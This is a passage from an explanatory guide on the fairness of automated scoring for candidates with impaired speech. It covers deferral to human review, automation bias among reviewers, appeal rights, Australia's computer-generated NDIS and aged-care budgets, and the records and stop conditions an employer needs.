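Candidates have information that the detector lacks, such as whether the captions worked. Suppose that 12 of the 20 inaccurate scores the detector missed are too low and eight are too high. Suppose also that half of the 12 people with low scores ask for a review, as do 3% of the 912 unflagged people with accurate scores, or about 27 people. Six of the 33 requests, or 18%, then involve an inaccurate score, compared with 2% of all unflagged scores. A request is therefore evidence of a problem, and staff shouldn't dismiss it because the software didn't flag the score.

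Appeals also miss some errors. In this example 14 remain, because six people whose scores were too low didn't appeal and the eight whose scores were too high had no reason to. A right to request changes before the test can prevent some of these errors, which neither a detector nor an appeal can do.

### How deferral can harm the people it is meant to help

*Selective classification* means letting a model decide only the cases in which it is confident and defer the rest. This usually makes the remaining decisions more accurate on average. But Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that it can also widen the gap in accuracy between groups. In some groups, accuracy fell as the model deferred more cases.

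This can happen when a model's confidence is a good guide to its errors in one group but not in another. In this invented example, the software defers the least confident fifth of its scores in each group:

| | Typical speech | Impaired speech | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct scores before deferral | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 870 (87%) |
| Scores kept | 720 | 80 | 800 |
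| Correct scores among those kept | 702 (97.5%) | 48 (60%) | 750 (93.8%) |

Overall accuracy rises by almost seven points, so the vendor could report a success. But only people with typical speech benefit, so the gap between the groups grows from 30 to 37.5 points. Deferring a fifth of cases is not extreme, since the methods Alsayed compared deferred 7% to 29% of answers in the final test.

Jones and colleagues also found that selective classification can work well when a model is equally accurate across groups before it defers any cases. The same problem can also affect models that predict a number, as most scoring software does. Shah and colleagues showed in 2022 that such a model's predictions for a minority group can get worse as it defers more cases. They also proved that certain conditions on what the model learns prevent this, and proposed training methods based on those conditions.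 These results concern groups that the researchers could identify, so they offer less help with rare or undisclosed disabilities.

An employer's safest option is to improve the scorer for people with impaired speech before relying on it to refer doubtful answers to a person. If the employer can't do that, a person should mark all answers from these speakers, however confident the software is.

Deferring a decision can also harm people by delaying their results. Suppose the employer sends the 932 unflagged results to recruiters at once but takes two weeks to review the 68 flagged ones. If it fills the jobs in the meantime, all 68 people lose their chance, including the 38 whose scores were right. With the 20 errors the detector missed, the process fails 88 people, compared with 50 if the employer had not used a detector.

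The employer can avoid this by holding everyone's results until the reviews are finished. If that would take too long, the employer needs more reviewers or fewer automated tests. Even a short delay can matter to someone who faces it with every application. Accessibility Standards Canada calls this kind of build-up "cumulative harm" and counts minor harms towards it.

### Whether a human reviewer does better

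Human review corrects an error only if the reviewer notices it and is willing to overrule the software. If reviewers approve half of the 30 wrong scores the detector flagged, the detector and reviewers together correct 15 of the 50 errors.

Even experts tend to follow a machine's suggestion. In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

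Something similar happens in hiring. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose between job applicants with or without help from a simulated AI. With no AI, or an unbiased one, they chose applicants of different races equally often. When the AI favoured one race, they chose that group's applicants up to 90% of the time. Neither experiment looked at disability, but nothing in their results suggests that reviewers would be more independent when the applicant is disabled.

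Reviewers should therefore mark an answer before they see the software's score. They also shouldn't know whether a detector flagged it, so the employer needs to mix in some unflagged answers.

Reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare, so OCAD University suggests occasionally giving them an invented case with a known correct answer, without telling them. An employer could show reviewers a good answer from a volunteer with dysarthria alongside a low score from the software. A reviewer who approves the low score may have stopped paying attention, or may not understand the speech well enough to judge it. OCAD University warns that reviewers without the right knowledge provide only false assurance.

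Independent reviewers can still be prejudiced, and human employers appear to penalise disabled applicants more than language models do. Training and fair procedures can reduce this bias but not remove it. The employer should compare software plus human review with its own staff working unaided on the same answers, and not assume that either is better.

### The right to be an exception

A candidate who appeals usually has to argue that the score is wrong, which is hard to do without seeing the transcript or the scoring model. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that the decision-maker should instead take reasonable care to rule out that a person is an exception before presuming that a rule learned from data suits them, even if the rule is very accurate. The decision-maker should take more care when a mistake would do more harm. Cen and Raghavan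 suggest considering how far the rule accounts for the individual's circumstances, how uncertain its result is and how much harm it could do.

This right doesn't guarantee an error-free decision. A suitable rule can still make mistakes, and a candidate can't cancel a result just because they dislike it. Software that picked candidates at random would be unsuitable for everyone, even though it would sometimes be right. Cen and Raghavan add that accuracy is only another way of counting mistakes. The tool in the example above is right about 95% of candidates, but that figure doesn't establish that it is suitable for someone with severe dysarthria.

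In hiring, this would change what a candidate has to show. Someone whose speech the software has rarely or never processed would need to give a reason to doubt that the tool suits them. The employer would then have to check the score or use another method.

There are good reasons to apply one rule to everyone. Exceptions take time, and they may go to people who argue well or can pay for expert reports. Staff can also make exceptions out of favouritism or prejudice, and outsiders find a hundred individual judgements harder to check than one fixed formula. When people compete for a limited number of jobs, an exception for one person may also deprive someone else of a job.

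These arguments are stronger against exceptions that nobody has to explain than against exceptions in general, because a formula can be consistent and still give every dysarthric speaker the same undeserved low mark. An employer can get much of the benefit of uniform rules by handling exceptions through a uniform process. It can publish the grounds for a review, require written reasons, have a second person check a sample of decisions, and apply the same standard of skill to everyone.

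### Australia's computer-generated support budgets

Australia is about to try something close to the opposite. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as personal care and equipment, and had 774,456 participants in March 2026. At present, software helps draft a participant's budget, and staff can change the draft before approving it.

Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, reported on an internal briefing about a new process for producing NDIS plans. An assessor will interview the participant, complete a questionnaire and check the information with them. A tool called I-CAN will then turn it into a budget. A director told staff that they would not be able to alter the budget, and could only accept the assessment behind it or request a new one.

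Managers also said staff would not have to consider medical evidence the participant supplied. According to legal advice described at the briefing, the appeals tribunal could order another assessment but could no longer change the plan.

The agency that runs the scheme says the new method will reduce human error, make plans more consistent and save participants the cost of collecting medical evidence. These are real benefits, and the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026) notes that an independent review in 2023 had recommended a more consistent way to assess needs and set budgets. But the digest also says the wider legislation mainly aims to slow the growth in costs and participant numbers, so fairness is not the only motive.

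The agency denies that the system is automated, on the grounds that trained people will carry out the assessments. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, reply that human involvement makes a system less automated only if the person has real power over the outcome. Their argument is better than the agency's when the questions don't cover someone's needs, because a second assessment with the same questions may leave out the same needs.

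Under the existing appeal route, people brought 7,132 new cases to the tribunal in the year to June 2025, and the agency's decision changed in 73% of them. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some decisions may have changed after new evidence arrived, so 73% is not the error rate for all the agency's decisions. Still, the figure suggests that limiting the tribunal's powers could leave many errors uncorrected.

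Parliament passed the legislation after the briefing, on 19 August 2026, and it received assent the next day, according to the NDIS (2026). The agency had intended to start the new planning system in mid-2026, but it is now due to start on 1 April 2027.

The legislation contains separate powers to automate decisions. As introduced, the bill let computer programs make some decisions that involve discretion, and allowed only the agency's chief executive to replace a wrong decision. Brennan and colleagues warned that this would create a backlog in one office and leave most errors unexamined. They wanted ordinary officers to have that power.

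The government's summaries of its later amendments list no such change, though they do list some safeguards. The agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). An independent review in 2029 will examine the effect on appeal rights, among other things. Seven days gives outsiders very little time to find out whom a system might misjudge, and anyone it does misjudge faces a long wait for the 2029 review.

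Participants who want a new assessment before the scheduled date must now show a significant and ongoing change in their abilities or circumstances. According to the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), if the agency doesn't answer within 90 days, the request legally counts as refused and the person can seek a review. This deadline is a useful protection against endless delay, and employers could adopt a much shorter one. But someone whose first assessment missed a need may have no change to report, and would probably have to challenge the plan itself.

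Australia's aged-care programme already uses a similar system. An algorithm calculates the funding level, and assessors can't replace it even if they consider it clinically inappropriate. On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

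The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were correct, so the investigation doesn't show how often it is wrong. The design lesson for other assessors is that people who meet an applicant and can see that a result is wrong need the power to correct it, or their knowledge is wasted.

### Records to keep, and when to stop

An employer needs to keep records to tell whether its process works. It should store them apart from the hiring file and note how each person answered, such as "typed" or "through an interpreter", instead of a diagnosis.

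| Record | What to calculate | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Share of each form of answer that the software flags, and share of flags that prove correct | One form of answer gets most of the flags, or almost no flag leads to a correction |
| Requests | Number made, granted and refused, and the reasons | Hardly anyone asks, or staff refuse most requests |
| Outcomes | Share of flagged, accommodated and other candidates who advance or withdraw | Flagged people withdraw or miss out more often even when a reviewer confirms a good score |
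| Reversals | Share of reviews and appeals that change a score, and in which direction | Many changes have the same cause, or reviewers never change anything |
| Time | Days from flag or request to final result, including the slowest cases | Reviews finish after the employer has filled the jobs |

Few requests may mean that the test works well, or that candidates don't know they can ask. The employer can find out by asking a sample of candidates whether they knew.

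Reversal rates also need careful interpretation. Aged Care Guide reports that reviews in the Australian aged-care system upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 were found to have no legal standing. The reversal rate is 59% if it counts only decisions that were upheld, changed or set aside, but 24% if it counts all 541 requests. Either figure could mislead readers who don't know why so many people withdrew, because some may have got what they wanted and others may have given up.

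These records don't show errors that nobody flagged or appealed, so the employer should also have people mark a random sample of ordinary answers. In the example above, 20 of the 932 unflagged scores were wrong. A sample of 100 would include about two of them on average, but would have roughly a 10% chance of including none, so the employer should repeat the check and add up the results.

Random checks also find scores that are too high, which candidates have no reason to appeal. Errors in people's favour can be common. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit estimate that Australia's pension system overpaid people by A$3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024, and underpaid them by A$1.33 billion.

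The employer should decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool. A few cases are enough reason to stop if they share an identifiable cause. For example, if three candidates use the same communication device and independent markers score all three far higher than the software does, the employer should stop using the software to score answers given with that device, without waiting for a statistically significant result.

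It should suspend the tool for everyone in any of these situations:

- Random checks find more or larger errors than the limit it set beforehand.
- Reviews keep changing scores and nobody can work out which other candidates have the same problem.
- Reviewers regularly approve the wrong scores planted to test them.
- Reviews take so long that a corrected score no longer affects who gets the job.

The vendor should fix the fault and test the new version on the answers that exposed it before anyone uses the tool again. The employer should have people rescore any earlier candidates the fault could have affected whose recordings it still lawfully holds, and should contact anyone it wrongly rejected.
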